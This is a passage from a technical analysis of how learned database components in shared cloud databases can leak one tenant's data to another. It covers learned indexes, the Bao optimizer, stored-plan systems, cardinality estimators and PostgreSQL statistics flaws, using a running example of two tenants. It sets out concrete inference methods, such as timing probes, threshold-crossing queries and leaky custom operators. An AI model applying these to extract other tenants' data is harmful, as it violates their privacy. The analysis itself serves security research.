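The two PGM-indexes had different latencies even at ε = 8 and ε = 16, where they had the same height. An extra level therefore cannot be the only explanation for the difference.

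The index's height would also reveal little. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *The Anatomy of Piecewise-Linear Learned Indexes*, prove that the upper levels of a standard PGM-index soon stop reflecting the spacing of the original keys. Within a level or two, each list is shorter than the one below by a factor of about 20ε², whatever the original keys were. At ε = 8 the factor is about 1,354, so a table of up to a billion keys needs only two to four levels. Even if Alder could read the height exactly, it would learn less than two bits, and most changes in Birch's data would leave the height unchanged.

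The number of segments on the bottom level carries more information. For keys with independent random gaps, Chen and Zhang show that one segment covers on average about

3.54 × ε² / v keys

where v is the variance of the gaps between neighbouring keys divided by the square of the average gap. Evenly spaced keys have v = 0, and keys scattered at random have v = 1. The formula has this shape because irregular gaps make the points wander away from any straight line like a random walk. After m keys they have strayed by about √(mv) positions, so they reach the limit of ε after roughly ε²/v keys. With 100 million keys and ε = 64, random scatter produces about 6,900 segments, and gaps with v = 4 produce about 27,600.

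More segments make the index larger, so less of it fits in the processor's cache, and lookups can slow down even when the height stays the same. This should matter most at small ε, since by the same formula an index over randomly scattered keys has about 16,000 times as many segments at ε = 8 as at ε = 1024. Branch prediction may also contribute. A processor guesses the outcome of each comparison in advance and loses time when it guesses wrong. If the index's predictions err by varying amounts, the comparisons are harder to guess, although their number is the same.

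The segment count seems to have a modest effect on speed. In *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) inserted keys chosen to break up the segments, a kind of attack that targets speed or memory rather than secrecy. Adding 10% more keys made the index up to 120 times larger but raised query time by at most 22%. So Birch's keys could greatly change the structure of a shared index while changing Alder's latencies only a little.

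Chen and Zhang's theory also suggests that many distributions are hard to tell apart. If keys are random draws from any smooth distribution, neighbouring gaps look locally like random scatter, with v = 1, so the number of segments is nearly the same whatever the distribution's overall shape. For example, two retailers that each receive a million orders a year at random moments would have indexes with almost the same number of segments, even if business peaks gently in spring for one and in autumn for the other. A sudden sale would add only a few segments, at the moments when the rate of orders jumps. The count mainly reflects small-scale irregularity, such as orders that arrive in batches or customer numbers with large unused blocks.

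The PGM experiment found a difference between two whole datasets, so the story of Birch's busy week in March does not describe it well. In the story, Alder noticed slow lookups in one week, which requires an index whose errors grow near Birch's keys.

### How far the attack reaches

Schuster and colleagues chose both distributions and measured the timings locally. The attacker had to tell two known distributions apart, as in the coin-toss test for distribution inference. A real attacker has to consider many possible distributions, and a single latency may be consistent with many of them.

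A change in height slows all lookups alike, so Alder can't use its own fast lookups as a baseline. Alder would have to calibrate on a copy of the system, where a difference in hardware or in the total number of keys might easily shift the latency by more than 49 nanoseconds.

These timings also cover little more than the index itself. In Dar and colleagues' tests, an empty lookup took 377 microseconds, about 7,700 times the 49-nanosecond gap, and network noise was 34 microseconds. With that much noise, detecting the same gap with a 5% rate of each error would take about 5.2 million timings, according to the sample-size formula. Lookups sent one after another at 377 microseconds each would take about 33 minutes to produce them.

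The half-hour estimate assumes that the noise is independent and does not drift. If the server became 0.1% slower after calibration, each query would take 377 nanoseconds longer, nearly eight times the gap. Alder could alternate its lookups with a reference query that does not use the index and compare the two averages. This would cancel slow drift but require four times as many timings, or a little over two hours. The noise may also be higher. In Dar and colleagues' test for a hidden patient, the total variation in a single timing was about 100 microseconds. That much noise would multiply both the number of timings and the time they take by nine.

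However, Alder can look up many keys in a single query. If it requests 1,000 of its own keys and the database finds each of them through the index, the gaps add up to 49 microseconds. With 34 microseconds of noise, six timings would be enough. This estimate is too optimistic, since a longer query also picks up more noise on the server, but it suggests that the network is not a reliable barrier. The experiment doesn't show whether a gap of this size survives inside a complete database, which is a more important question.

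With a composite index, which sorts keys by tenant first, Alder's lookups could not reveal much about where Birch's keys cluster. Birch's keys would be in a separate stretch of the index, and few bottom segments would cover keys of both tenants. The upper levels and the total size would still depend on everyone's keys, so a difference between whole datasets might remain visible. This is an inference from the design, unsupported by measurement.

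### Indexes that accept updates

Databases that constantly receive new rows need an index that can change without a complete rebuild. ALEX, a prominent learned index of this kind, uses linear models over arrays with gaps for new keys, and expands or splits an array when it becomes too full. It probably leaks more than the PGM-index because it sets no fixed limit on prediction errors, so lookups can be slower where linear models fit the keys poorly. Its structure also depends on past insertions as well as the current keys, which is another reason to expect more leakage.

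Jue's measurements support this only for insertions into a running index. Adding up to 20% adversarial keys before building ALEX slowed lookups of the original keys by a factor of at most 1.03, and most of the variation was noise. When he inserted such keys afterwards, they slowed lookups by a factor of up to 2.8, and random keys often slowed them as much as keys chosen with knowledge of the index's internal state. One tenant's writes can therefore affect another tenant's latency far more than in the PGM experiment.

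That is not yet a leak of anything specific. Jue's experiments, like those in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* (2024), were designed to make ALEX perform badly, not to infer the inserted keys from the latencies. He also used the B-tree control only for keys added before construction, so part of the later slowdown may come simply from having more keys. His result on the Facebook dataset is still suggestive. The inserted keys fell within a narrow part of the key order and damaged only a small region, so the average slowdown was the smallest of the four datasets. Local damage is more useful than general damage to an attacker who wants to know where another tenant's keys are, because lookups elsewhere provide a baseline.

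*Dynamic Indexing Through Learned Indices with Worst-case Guarantees* (2025) says that the updatable version of the PGM-index instead divides n keys into about log n groups and builds a separate static index for each. In the textbook form of this method, each group is twice as large as the one before, and full groups merge. After 1,023 insertions there are ten groups to search, and after one more there is only one. Alder's latency could then depend on the total number of keys all tenants have inserted, regardless of how those keys are spaced.

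Deletions could leave a longer trace. In the worst case, range query time on this index grows with the largest number of keys the index has ever held, even if most are now gone. If Birch deleted a large batch of old orders, Alder's range queries might therefore stay slow and reveal that the table was once much larger.

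## How a learned query optimizer reveals past queries

An optimizer that learns from experience can reveal which queries other tenants have run. Schuster and colleagues simulated such an attack on Bao, a research optimizer. For about a quarter of the queries they tried, the attacker could sometimes tell with confidence that the query had run recently. The latency differences can be whole seconds, compared with nanoseconds for the learned index, but they appear much less reliably.

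### How Bao chooses a plan

PostgreSQL can join two tables in several ways. A nested loop join searches the second table once for every row of the first, which suits a short first table. A hash join loads one table into a lookup structure in memory and then reads the other once, which suits long tables. A wrong row estimate can make the optimizer choose the slower method.

No fixed rule solves this problem. In an example from *Bao* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2021), forbidding nested loops made one benchmark query three times faster and another almost fifty times slower. Bao, short for "bandit optimizer", therefore decides separately for each query which methods to forbid. It keeps PostgreSQL's optimizer and steers it with groups of on/off settings. Marcus and colleagues used 48 groups, each of which allows at least one of three ways to join tables and at least one of three ways to read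 them. Each group is called an arm, after the lever of a slot machine, because the task resembles choosing among machines with unknown payouts.

Bao handles a query in five steps:

1. PostgreSQL's optimizer produces a plan under each arm. Some of these plans may be identical.
2. A neural network predicts how long each plan would take.
3. The database runs the plan with the shortest predicted time.
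4. When the query finishes, Bao records the plan and the time it took. It learns nothing about the plans it did not run.
5. At regular intervals, Bao trains a new network on the last N records, which form its training window.

If Bao always used the network that best fits its records, it might never find that an arm it rarely chose was faster. Thompson sampling avoids this by picking a model at random, with a higher chance for models that fit the records better. Bao approximates this by drawing N records at random, with replacement, from the N in the window and training the network on them. A given record is left out with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%. Two networks trained on the same window can therefore choose different arms for the same query, and a recent query may have no effect on the current network.

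### From a past query to another tenant's latency

Suppose Alder and Birch both subscribe to a database of company accounts that every subscriber may read. Birch is thinking of buying a supplier and runs a long query about it. Bao predicts 9 seconds for a plan with a nested loop and 11 seconds for a plan with a hash join, so it chooses the nested loop, which actually takes 20 seconds. This result enters the training window, and after retraining, Bao predicts 18 seconds for the nested loop and still 11 for the hash join. When Alder runs the same query, Bao chooses the hash join, which takes 6 seconds. If Birch had not run the query first, Bao would have chosen the nested loop for Alder, and the query would have taken 20 seconds.

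To interpret the 6 seconds, Alder first needs a copy of the data, a copy of Bao and the list of arms. It then runs the query under each arm on its own machine to learn which latency belongs to which arm. It also trains its copy of Bao many times, with and without the query in the window, to learn which arms become more common when the query is there.

This works best for slow queries. On one type of server, Bao cut the 99th-percentile latency in Marcus and colleagues' film-database workload from 130 seconds to under 20, but cut the median by less than 5%. Choosing a plan with Bao can also take around 200 milliseconds, so providers have good reason to switch it off for short queries. The single-row lookups in the earlier attacks would probably reveal very little through Bao.

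The network's inputs also limit what the attacker can learn about a query. For each step of a plan, the network receives the type of operation and the estimated row count and cost, but no table or column names. If searches for two suppliers produce the same plans with the same estimates, the network cannot distinguish them. Alder may then learn that someone ran a query of a certain shape, but not which supplier it was about.

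Marcus and colleagues also included an option to tell the network how much of each table was cached. With that option, Bao's choice of plan can depend on what other tenants have just read, even if their queries never enter the training window. This would be an ordinary cache leak, but a change in the query plan could make it much easier to measure.

### The simulated attack

Schuster and colleagues first compared 40 queries with Bao switched on and off. This comparison can show whether Bao's choices affect latency, but it cannot isolate the effect of one tenant's past query because switching Bao off removes the influence of the whole training window.

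In a simulated attack, the attacker had to decide whether a target query was in Bao's training window, which held 100 queries. The simulation used 167 targets, each with 16 joins. To isolate each target's effect, the researchers trained Bao 50 times with the target in the window and 50 times with another query in its place. The attacker could measure the target's latency to within one second, which was meant to reveal the arm Bao had chosen.

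The two measures used in the results are precision, the share of the attacker's claims that are correct, and recall, the share of relevant cases in which the attacker makes the claim.

| Attacker's claim | Share of targets with precision above 0.9 | Average recall for those targets |
|---|---|---|
| The target ran | 25% | 0.24 |
| The target did not run | 47% | 0.15 |

For about 42 of the 167 targets (25%), some arm was a reliable sign that the query had run, but Bao chose that arm in only about a quarter of the trainings that included the query. If Birch had run one of the targets, picked at random, the attacker would therefore have had about a 6% chance of detecting it with this level of confidence from a single network.

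Bao's random sampling of its training data may explain part of the low recall. If the simulation used Bao's usual training method, about 18 of the 50 training runs with the target in the window would have left the target out by chance.

One second is a coarse enough measurement that network noise hardly matters. Server load is a bigger problem. A plan that takes 20 seconds on Alder's idle copy may take 25 on a server with many other users, and Alder could mistake it for a different plan.

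### Chance and base rates

The researchers chose the arm that best revealed each target after seeing the results, which makes some of the results look better than they are. Suppose Bao chose a certain arm in only three of the 100 trainings, for reasons unrelated to the target. All three would still fall among the trainings with the target about 12% of the time, giving the arm a precision of 1. If a query has several such rare arms, at least one is quite likely to reach that precision by chance.

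Chance cannot explain the stronger cases. A recall of 0.24 means 12 of 50 trainings, and if the arm were unrelated to the query, all 12 choices would fall on the chosen side only about once in 9,000 tries. But 0.24 is an average, so some targets may have had much lower recall, and the average for "did not run" was only 0.15. So some of the 47% are probably due to chance. Testing the chosen arms on a fresh set of trainings would show how many.

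The precision figures also depend on the even split between trainings with and without the target. For a target with precision 0.95 and recall 0.24, the attacker flags 24 of every 100 trainings that included the target and about 1.3 of every 100 that did not, since 5% of all flags are false (24 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 1.3). The membership advantage is therefore about 0.23.

Suppose Alder has a list of 1,000 queries of this kind that Birch might have run, and Birch ran ten of them. On average, Alder flags 2.4 of those ten and about 12.5 of the other 990, so Birch ran only about 16% of the flagged queries.

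Even this estimate is uncertain, because 50 trainings are too few to measure a false-positive rate of 1.3%. If the attack produced no false positives in 50 trainings, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, and then only about 4% of the flagged queries would be genuine.

The attack is more useful against a single query that Alder already suspects. If other evidence makes it 50% likely that Birch has looked into a certain supplier, one positive result raises the probability to 95%. A "did not run" result can help when Alder expects a query to run. If Birch runs a certain report in 90% of weeks, a "did not run" result with precision 0.95 and recall 0.15 raises the probability that Birch skipped the report that week from 10% to about 68%.

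### From the simulation to a live database

The attacker in the simulation needed the data, the arms and an offline copy of the system. That is realistic for subscribers to a common reference database, but much less so for two retailers who can read only their own orders, since neither could reproduce the plans that PostgreSQL would choose for the combined table. The attack also depends on the other queries in the window, which Alder does not know on a live system. Those queries change all the time, so an arm that reveals Birch's query one day may not reveal it the next.

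The simulation also used a small window. Marcus and colleagues recommend keeping the last 2,000 queries and retraining after every 100. One query then makes up 0.05% of the training data instead of 1%, so its influence is probably weaker, although neural networks can memorise single examples. However, the query stays in the window for 20 successive networks, and random sampling includes it in the training data for about 13 of them.

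A query leaves a stronger trace when it is repeated. *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (Yi, Tian and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of Amazon's Redshift database service that found more than half of all queries repeat within 24 hours. If Birch runs the same report five times within one window, the chance that the lottery misses all five is below 1%. A routine report should therefore be easier to detect than a single search about a takeover, though it is usually less sensitive.

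Alder cannot simply repeat its measurement to improve the odds. Repeating the query against the same network will usually produce the same arm, which reduces timing noise but not the randomness of training. Waiting for a new network does not help, because Bao records Alder's own probe, so the next window contains the target whether or not Birch ever ran it. The probe also stays in the window longer than Birch's query, because it entered later. If Birch ran the query only once, Alder can test for it cleanly only until Bao first trains on the probe.

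Alder could get around this by probing with a similar query, if its offline copy shows that the target affects that query. It could also cancel a probe that takes too long, since Bao adds a plan to its records only after the query finishes. In the supplier example, Alder could cancel after 10 seconds and would already know that Bao did not choose the 6-second plan. These are inferences from Bao's design that the simulation did not test.

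A provider could also accidentally make the attack far easier. Bao has a mode that adds its predicted running time and recommended arm to the output of EXPLAIN, PostgreSQL's command for printing a plan. EXPLAIN does not run the query, so a tenant allowed to use it could get predictions from the network as often as it liked without leaving a record in the window.

Old queries may still have a faint effect on Bao after they drop out of the window. Birch's query changes which arms Bao chooses for later queries, and Bao then trains on the results of those choices. How long this indirect effect would last is unknown, and it would be much harder to trace back to one query.

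No one seems to have published a replication of the Bao experiment. Sato and colleagues cite the paper but study attacks on indexes, as does Jue. Espiritu and Cash's 2026 survey of timing attacks on databases lists attacks that use indexes, compression, memory deduplication and processor caches, but none on a learned optimizer.

### Optimizers that store verified plans

Besides privacy, providers have performance reasons to avoid letting a model choose plans directly. *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?* (Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues, 2025) compared seven learned models with PostgreSQL's traditional cost formulas. The learned models predicted running times more accurately, but none of them chose better join orders in a standard benchmark. The queries took 510 seconds in total with PostgreSQL's choices and up to 832 seconds with the learned models' choices. Bao was not among the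 seven. It is less risky because it only steers PostgreSQL's own optimizer, but it can still make a query slower without warning.

Some newer systems therefore test plans offline, when the database is idle or on a copy of the data, and store the faster ones. LimeQO, by Yi and colleagues, keeps a table of measured running times, with a row for each query and a column for each arm. When a tenant sends a query, the database uses the fastest plan measured for that query, or PostgreSQL's default plan if LimeQO has found nothing better. A query that LimeQO has never seen always gets the default plan. AutoSteer and QO-Advisor, two earlier systems built for production use, also store plans they have verified.

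Using stored plans protects tenants from bad predictions, but it could make the leak worse if tenants share the store. If Alder sends a query for the first time and the database runs it with a stored plan, another tenant must have sent the same query before. A false alarm can come only from a timing error, whereas with Bao, the arm that suggests a past query can also appear by chance because training is random.

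The base rates then look very different. Suppose that half of Birch's past queries have a stored plan that is noticeably faster, and that Alder mistakes a default plan for a stored one once in 1,000 tries. If Birch ran ten of Alder's 1,000 candidates, Alder would flag five of them and about one query that Birch never ran, so about 83% of the flags would be correct. Both rates are invented, but a false-positive rate this low is plausible when the plans' running times differ by several seconds.

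A stored plan in LimeQO would also reveal more about the query than Bao's network would, since that network receives only the shape of a plan and its estimates. LimeQO stores plans for identical queries, so a match could confirm the exact query, including the name of the company in it.

The trace may last for years. Yi and colleagues tested how often the best arm changes as a database grows, using ten years of data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The best arm had changed for 1% of queries after a month, 10% after a year and 21% after two years. The provider therefore has little reason to delete old plans to keep queries fast, and the design doesn't remove them after a fixed number of queries, unlike Bao, whose training window does.

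The leak is limited because LimeQO starts to optimize a query only after its second occurrence, so a query that Birch ran once would have no stored plan. Many queries also have no plan that is much better than the default. In one benchmark, perfect choices would have cut the total running time by 65%, but no choice of arms could save more than 25% for the Stack Exchange queries.

Alder might still detect a query that Birch ran only once. Alder's first probe would count as the second occurrence, and LimeQO could then begin testing plans for the query. If Alder sends the query again a few days later and it runs faster, someone else must have sent it before Alder did. If it is still slow, Alder learns little, because LimeQO may not have found a better plan or may not have tested any yet.

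LimeQO uses its learned model only to choose which plans to test next. The model looks for queries that respond to the arms in similar ways, much as a film website recommends films that people with similar tastes enjoyed. Birch's queries could therefore affect how soon Alder's queries become faster, but that signal is probably weak. Most of the danger comes from the shared store of plans, which would reveal past queries in the same way without a model.

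Yi and colleagues designed LimeQO for speed and did not consider tenants who distrust one another. The attack on stored plans follows from how the system works, but it remains untested.

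## How cardinality estimators can reveal hidden data

Tenants of ordinary PostgreSQL databases have been able to read values from hidden rows because the cardinality estimator keeps samples of the data. PostgreSQL's developers have fixed three such flaws since 2017. Learned estimators also hold information about every tenant's rows or queries, but nobody seems to have published a privacy attack on one, so the ways they could leak this information are inferred from their design.

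### Three kinds of estimator

What an estimator retains about each tenant depends on how it predicts row counts.

Most databases estimate cardinality from stored statistics. PostgreSQL samples each table and stores, for each column, a list of the most common values with their frequencies and a histogram whose boundaries divide the other values into groups of equal size. If 3% of the sampled orders come from Leeds, the estimator predicts that 3% of all orders do. The listed values and the histogram boundaries are real values from the sampled rows.

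A query-driven model trains on past queries, each paired with the number of rows it matched, and learns to predict that number from the query. It can retain traces of tenants' queries and the resulting counts, even though it never reads the rows. *PACE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists Microsoft's SCOPE, Amazon's Redshift and Huawei's GaussDB among the commercial systems that use such models.

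A data-driven model learns from the rows themselves. It approximates how often each combination of values occurs, often by predicting one column at a time:

P(town, product, price) = P(town) × P(product | town) × P(price | town, product)

Separate statistics for each column would miss the fact that a product sells only in Leeds, whereas this model can represent it. It may therefore hold more about Birch's rows than a histogram does, but past queries leave no trace in it. Wu and Cong (2021), in *A Unified Deep Model of Learning from both Data and Queries*, combine the two approaches, so their model could retain traces of both. (Sketches that count the distinct items in a stream, which Desfontaines, Lochbihler and Basin (2018), in *Cardinality Estimators do not Preserve Privacy*, show to be almost as sensitive as raw data, share the name but are a different object.)

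### How PostgreSQL's statistics exposed hidden values

PostgreSQL keeps its statistics in a table that only administrators may read, but the estimator has to compare them with each tenant's query. If Alder asks for orders from Leeds, the estimator runs the equality operator on each common value to look for Leeds. PostgreSQL also lets users define their own operators. PostgreSQL's *Planner Statistics and Security* explains that such an operator can leak the values it receives, for example by writing them to another table or showing them in an error message.

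Alder could therefore define an operator that tests equality and also copies its inputs into a table Alder owns. When Alder used the operator in a query, the estimator would run it on the stored common values, which would copy some of Birch's data into Alder's table. This attack would give Alder the actual values, without having to infer them from timing.

The first fix, made in 2017 and described in Eisentraut's *Add security checks to selectivity estimation functions*, lets the estimator run an operator on the statistics only if the user has permission to read the table or column, or if the operator is leakproof. Otherwise the planner proceeds as if there were no statistics, which may produce a slower plan.

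That check did not protect tenants who share a table. Alder has permission to read the columns of the orders table because its own orders are there, and only a row-level policy hides Birch's orders. *Fix security checks for selectivity estimation functions with RLS* (Rasheed, 2019) closed this gap by requiring the operator to be leakproof whenever a row-level policy applies to the table, whatever permissions the user has on the columns.

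The 2019 fix missed tables that the provider had split into partitions. The planner creates an internal entry for each partition and leaves its list of security conditions empty, because the policy applies to the parent table. The estimator checked the partition's entry, found no policy, and let the operator run. The fix also left a gap for views, which are stored queries that act like tables. The estimator checked whether the view's owner could read the underlying data, but not whether the current user could read the view. Rasheed (2025), in *Fix security checks in selectivity estimation functions*, moved the first check to the parent table and added a check of all views before planning begins. Until then, histograms and lists of common values could both leak, according to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-8713* (2025).

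All three flaws have the same general cause. The statistics combine values from a whole column, but permission to see a value depends on the user, the row and the view the query uses. The planner reads these statistics before the database applies the row policy, so its developers had to implement the access rules a second time, and they twice overlooked a case.

PostgreSQL's *CVE-2017-7484* (2017) gives the first flaw 4.3 on the usual severity scale from 0 to 10, and the 2025 flaw scores 3.1. However, INCIBE's *CVE-2017-7484* (2017), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the first flaw 7.5, or high. For the 2019 flaw, OSV's *CVE-2019-10130* (2019) gives 4.3 and MITRE's *CVE-2019-10130* gives 3.1, because MITRE's score assumes that the attack is harder to carry out. The low scores also assume a limited loss of confidentiality, which seems fair for a column of towns, but less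 so for a column of diagnoses in which some of the common values come from a small clinic's patients.

The fixes stop a tenant's operator from receiving the stored values, but hidden rows can still influence the estimates because PostgreSQL still uses the statistics with leakproof operators. It also uses general facts about a column, such as the number of distinct values, regardless of the user's permissions.

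### Estimates in the plan output

A tenant can detect hidden rows most easily if it is allowed to use EXPLAIN, which prints the estimated row count for each step of a plan. In an example from Tantor Labs' *How the Planner Uses Statistics*, a copy of a page from PostgreSQL's manual, the planner uses a histogram to estimate that 1,007 rows meet a range condition, and EXPLAIN prints that estimate.

Suppose EXPLAIN estimates 2,440 orders for a certain product, and Alder counts 100 such orders among its own. If the estimate covers all tenants' rows, about 2,340 orders belong to others. Alder can repeat this for any product, town or week without running the queries it explains. A learned estimator would reveal more if it were more accurate, particularly for combinations of conditions.

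A flaw unrelated to stored statistics also let an estimator reveal hidden data. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14668* (2026) describes a programming error that made an estimator treat a user's input as the wrong type of data and calculate its result from an arbitrary piece of the server's memory. The calculation lost precision, but PostgreSQL's developers thought an attacker could still recover much of the original content, and they rated the flaw 8.1.

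Approximate counts can also reveal more together than individually. *Digital Privacy Under Attack* (2023) traces this idea to Dinur and Nissim, who first showed how to reconstruct a database from the answers to many statistical queries. An attacker treats each answer as a constraint and looks for data that satisfy all of them.

Learned estimates are less suitable for finding a single hidden row. The query-driven models that Zhang and colleagues study always predict more than zero rows and are trained only on queries that matched at least one. Such a model may therefore give similar estimates for a patient number that exists and one that doesn't. The halving attack on row-level security would probably fail against it, because the attack must distinguish an empty range from one with a single hidden row.

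### When an estimate changes the plan

A tenant who cannot use EXPLAIN may still be able to infer an estimate from latency. A small change in an estimate can cause the optimizer to choose a different plan and sharply change the running time, as a change of arm does in Bao.

Suppose Alder and Birch are the only tenants, and a learned estimator predicts how many of their combined orders match a query's conditions, without applying the access policy. Alder's query finds orders for one product and joins them to a large table of postcodes that both firms may read. If the estimate is below 500 rows, the optimizer chooses a nested loop, which looks up one postcode per order. At 500 or more, it chooses a hash join, which reads the whole postcode table.

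Alder sold this product 100 times and wants to know how often Birch did. Order numbers are random and run from 0 to 999,999, so the condition "order number below 200,000" keeps about 20% of either firm's orders. Alder's query with that condition returns about 20 rows in 5 milliseconds. When Alder raises the limit to 210,000, the query returns about 21 rows but takes 300 milliseconds. The estimate must have crossed 500, because one more row of Alder's cannot explain the jump.

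If T is the model's estimate of both firms' orders for the product, then

0.20 × T < 500 ≤ 0.21 × T

so T lies between 2,381 and 2,500. Subtracting Alder's 100 orders leaves between 2,281 and 2,400 for Birch. Alder can narrow this down with finer steps. If the jump occurs between 204,000 and 205,000, T lies between about 2,439 and 2,451. By halving the range each time, Alder can find the right step among 1,000 with about ten queries.

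These limits enclose the model's estimate, which may be far from the true count. If the model could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the true count could be from about 1,600 to 3,700, and finer steps would not help. Changes over time might be more reliable. If the jump moves from 20% to 10% after the provider retrains the model, the estimate has doubled, and Birch's sales have probably risen a great deal even if both estimates are inaccurate.

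To carry out the attack, Alder must be able to write its own query conditions, including one that keeps a known share of Birch's hidden rows. It must also know the threshold at which the optimizer switches plans. A real optimizer compares the costs of whole plans, so the threshold is seldom a round number, but Alder could find it using a product that only Alder sells, for which it knows the total. The two plans must differ clearly in latency, and the provider must not retrain the model between calibration and attack. With a query-driven model, Alder's own probes may also become training examples and change the estimates it is trying to measure.

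In this example, nothing happens if the product has fewer than 500 orders in total, and Alder learns only that Birch sold fewer than 400. To learn more, Alder might widen its conditions to include several hundred of its own orders, bringing the estimate close to the threshold. A small number of Birch's orders could then push the estimate past it, provided the model is accurate enough to reflect them.

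A plan switch would help an attacker most where the row-level policy is quick to check. On a busy server, the ordinary timing attack on such a policy did little better than guessing, but a jump of about 300 milliseconds from a plan switch would be noticeable.

How much an estimator leaks depends partly on how it treats the access policy. If the policy is a simple condition such as "tenant = Alder", an accurate data-driven model would predict Alder's 20 rows, and Birch's sales would have no effect. PostgreSQL's default method multiplies the fractions for separate columns as if they were independent. If Alder owns half of all orders, the method estimates Alder's orders for any product as half of that product's total, so the estimate rises and falls with Birch's sales. Replacing the histograms with an accurate learned model could therefore reduce this leak, but the model would still leak through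 its errors, because every tenant's rows affect them.

### Permission checks on a joint model

PostgreSQL's permission checks work because the stored values belong to known columns and the estimator can ignore them if a check fails. A data-driven model has no separate part that holds Birch's rows, because training adjusts the same parameters for every row and column. A permission check would therefore have to withhold the whole model. Since every tenant in a shared table is barred from seeing some of its rows, a strict check would withhold the model from all of them.

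A learned estimator need not have PostgreSQL's three flaws. A model that takes the constants in a query and returns a row count does not have to run a tenant's operator on stored values. But some designs might keep a dictionary of each column's distinct values and run the operator on every entry to find matches. The old attack would then work again, and it would expose every distinct value in the column, whereas PostgreSQL's statistics contained only a sample.

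Developers often add new estimators to PostgreSQL as extensions. The manual says these should follow the same security rules as the built-in ones, but in practice this depends on each extension's author. Lane wrote in 2026, in *Require superuser to install a non-built-in selectivity estimator*, that it did not seem practical to expect extensions to reach a similar level of security in the near term. That comment concerned a flaw in the handling of data types, and PostgreSQL now lets only administrators attach a non-built-in estimator to an operator. This rule does not limit what a learned estimator's estimates reveal to tenants once it is installed.

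### Recovering data from counts and estimates

Schuster and colleagues survey eight kinds of learned component that users or processes may share, and conclude that machine learning makes timing attacks more likely in all of them. They don't cover cardinality estimators separately. The closest evidence on what an attacker could recover from an estimator comes from two papers written for other purposes.

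*SAM* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) rebuilds an approximate copy of a database from a log of queries and their true row counts. It is meant to let a cloud provider test its software for a customer whose data it cannot see. SAM trains a model of the joint distribution on this log alone, using the query-driven version of Wu and Cong's model. It then draws artificial rows from the model and assigns keys to link the tables if there are several.

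The researchers measured the result with the Q-error, the factor by which a count differs from the true count. They used 20,000 queries for each of two single tables and 100,000 for a film database with six joined tables, then compared row counts in the copy with those in the originals.

| Dataset | Queries used | Median Q-error | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, 48,000 rows | 20,000 | 1.27 | 2.50 |
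| Vehicle registrations, 11.6 million rows | 20,000 | 1.15 | 2.28 |
| Film database, six tables | 100,000 | 1.57 | 5.74 |

Half of the counts in the census copy were within a factor of 1.27 of the truth, although SAM had no access to the original rows. The film database was harder, and the worst count in the sample checked was off by a factor of 3,142. Recovery on this scale is fairly new, as an older method could process only 12 census queries in 12 hours.

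SAM can closely reproduce the data's distribution without reproducing the actual rows. For numerical columns with many values, it learns only how many rows fall between the constants that appear in the queries, then picks values at random within each interval. The paper does not test whether any artificial row matches a real person. For the two single tables, the researchers took the query constants from real rows, which gave SAM some help that an attacker could not get with hidden data.

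SAM also needs exact counts over all rows, and Alder can get those only for its own rows. Alder could try estimates instead. At ten timed queries per estimate, 20,000 estimates would take 200,000 queries, or at most 17 hours at 300 milliseconds each. The quality of the estimates is a bigger obstacle than the number of queries. SAM would learn the estimator's errors as if they were facts about the data, and counts too small to switch a plan would be missing.

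PACE, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, imitates the estimator in order to sabotage it. The attacker runs queries that make a query-driven model less accurate when the database retrains the model on them. In one example, the average Q-error rose from 11.1 to 2,658, and the time to run a set of test queries rose from 560 to 2,412 seconds.

To choose these queries, the attacker first builds a surrogate, a model that behaves like the hidden target model. The attacker trains six types of model and picks the one whose accuracy and speed on test queries are most similar to the target's, then trains a model of that type on the target's estimates and the true row counts. Zhang and colleagues report that the surrogate's parameters were very similar to the target's. A good surrogate would be useful for a privacy attack because the attacker could query it without limit and without leaving anything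 in the provider's log.

The attacker in PACE knows the column names and types but cannot see the stored data, the training queries or the model's parameters. It can read any estimate with EXPLAIN and get the true count by running the query. Schuster and colleagues point out that the usual ways of building a surrogate do not directly apply when the attacker cannot see the model's decisions. Without EXPLAIN, Alder would have to infer each estimate from plan switches. Row-level security would also limit Alder's true counts to its own rows, so any surrogate would have to learn about Birch's data from the estimates alone.

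## Filters, automatic tuning and models trained across customers

Providers also use models to decide which indexes to build, how to configure the server and which stored files a lookup can skip. Each of these decisions could reveal other tenants' activity, but every leak described in this section is conceptual. Schuster and colleagues built three exploits, none of which attacks a component of this kind, and the closest experiment, on filters, involved no machine learning.

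### Automatic indexes

An index speeds up searches on a column but takes up space and slows down insertions, so indexing every column is impractical. An automatic indexing service monitors queries, predicts which columns tenants will search, and creates or drops indexes to match. With workload forecasting, it can also build an index in advance, for example the day before a monthly rush.

Suppose the shared orders table records why customers return items, and tenants rarely search that column. The column has no index, so when Alder looks for an unusual reason, the database reads the whole table, which takes four seconds. In June, Birch starts to investigate a faulty product and searches the column hundreds of times. The service builds a temporary index, and Alder's next search takes five milliseconds. Alder searches the column too rarely to have caused this, so another tenant must be using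 it. When Birch finishes, the service drops the index and Alder's search takes four seconds again, so Alder can estimate how long the investigation lasted.

Alder can detect the difference with a single timing, but it learns only which column is busy. It doesn't learn which values Birch searched for or, if there are many tenants, who was searching. If the database already stores each tenant's rows together, Alder's search reads only its own rows, so the new index saves much less time. A human administrator who adds indexes for busy columns causes the same leak, though automation probably makes the response quicker and more regular. With forecasting, an index that appears before every month end reveals Birch's routine, but not whether Birch kept to it this month.

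Existing services may also act too rarely to reveal much. Microsoft's *Automatic tuning* describes how SnelStart, an online software provider, used the tuning service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The service carried out 262 operations on 210 databases in two months, little more than one per database. Microsoft also schedules changes for times when a database has little activity, which would make it harder for Alder to tell when Birch ran its searches. SnelStart gives each business its own database, so an index there reflects only that business's queries.

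Other automatic structures could leak in the same way. *Query Optimization in the Wild*, by Microsoft researcher Tian (2025), lists services that use machine learning to choose the order in which a table's rows are stored. Amazon's Redshift also decides automatically which query results to keep for reuse. A table's rows are usually stored in only one order. If the service sorts them by the column Birch searches most, Alder's searches on that column may become faster and its searches on the previous sort column slower.

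### Automatic configuration

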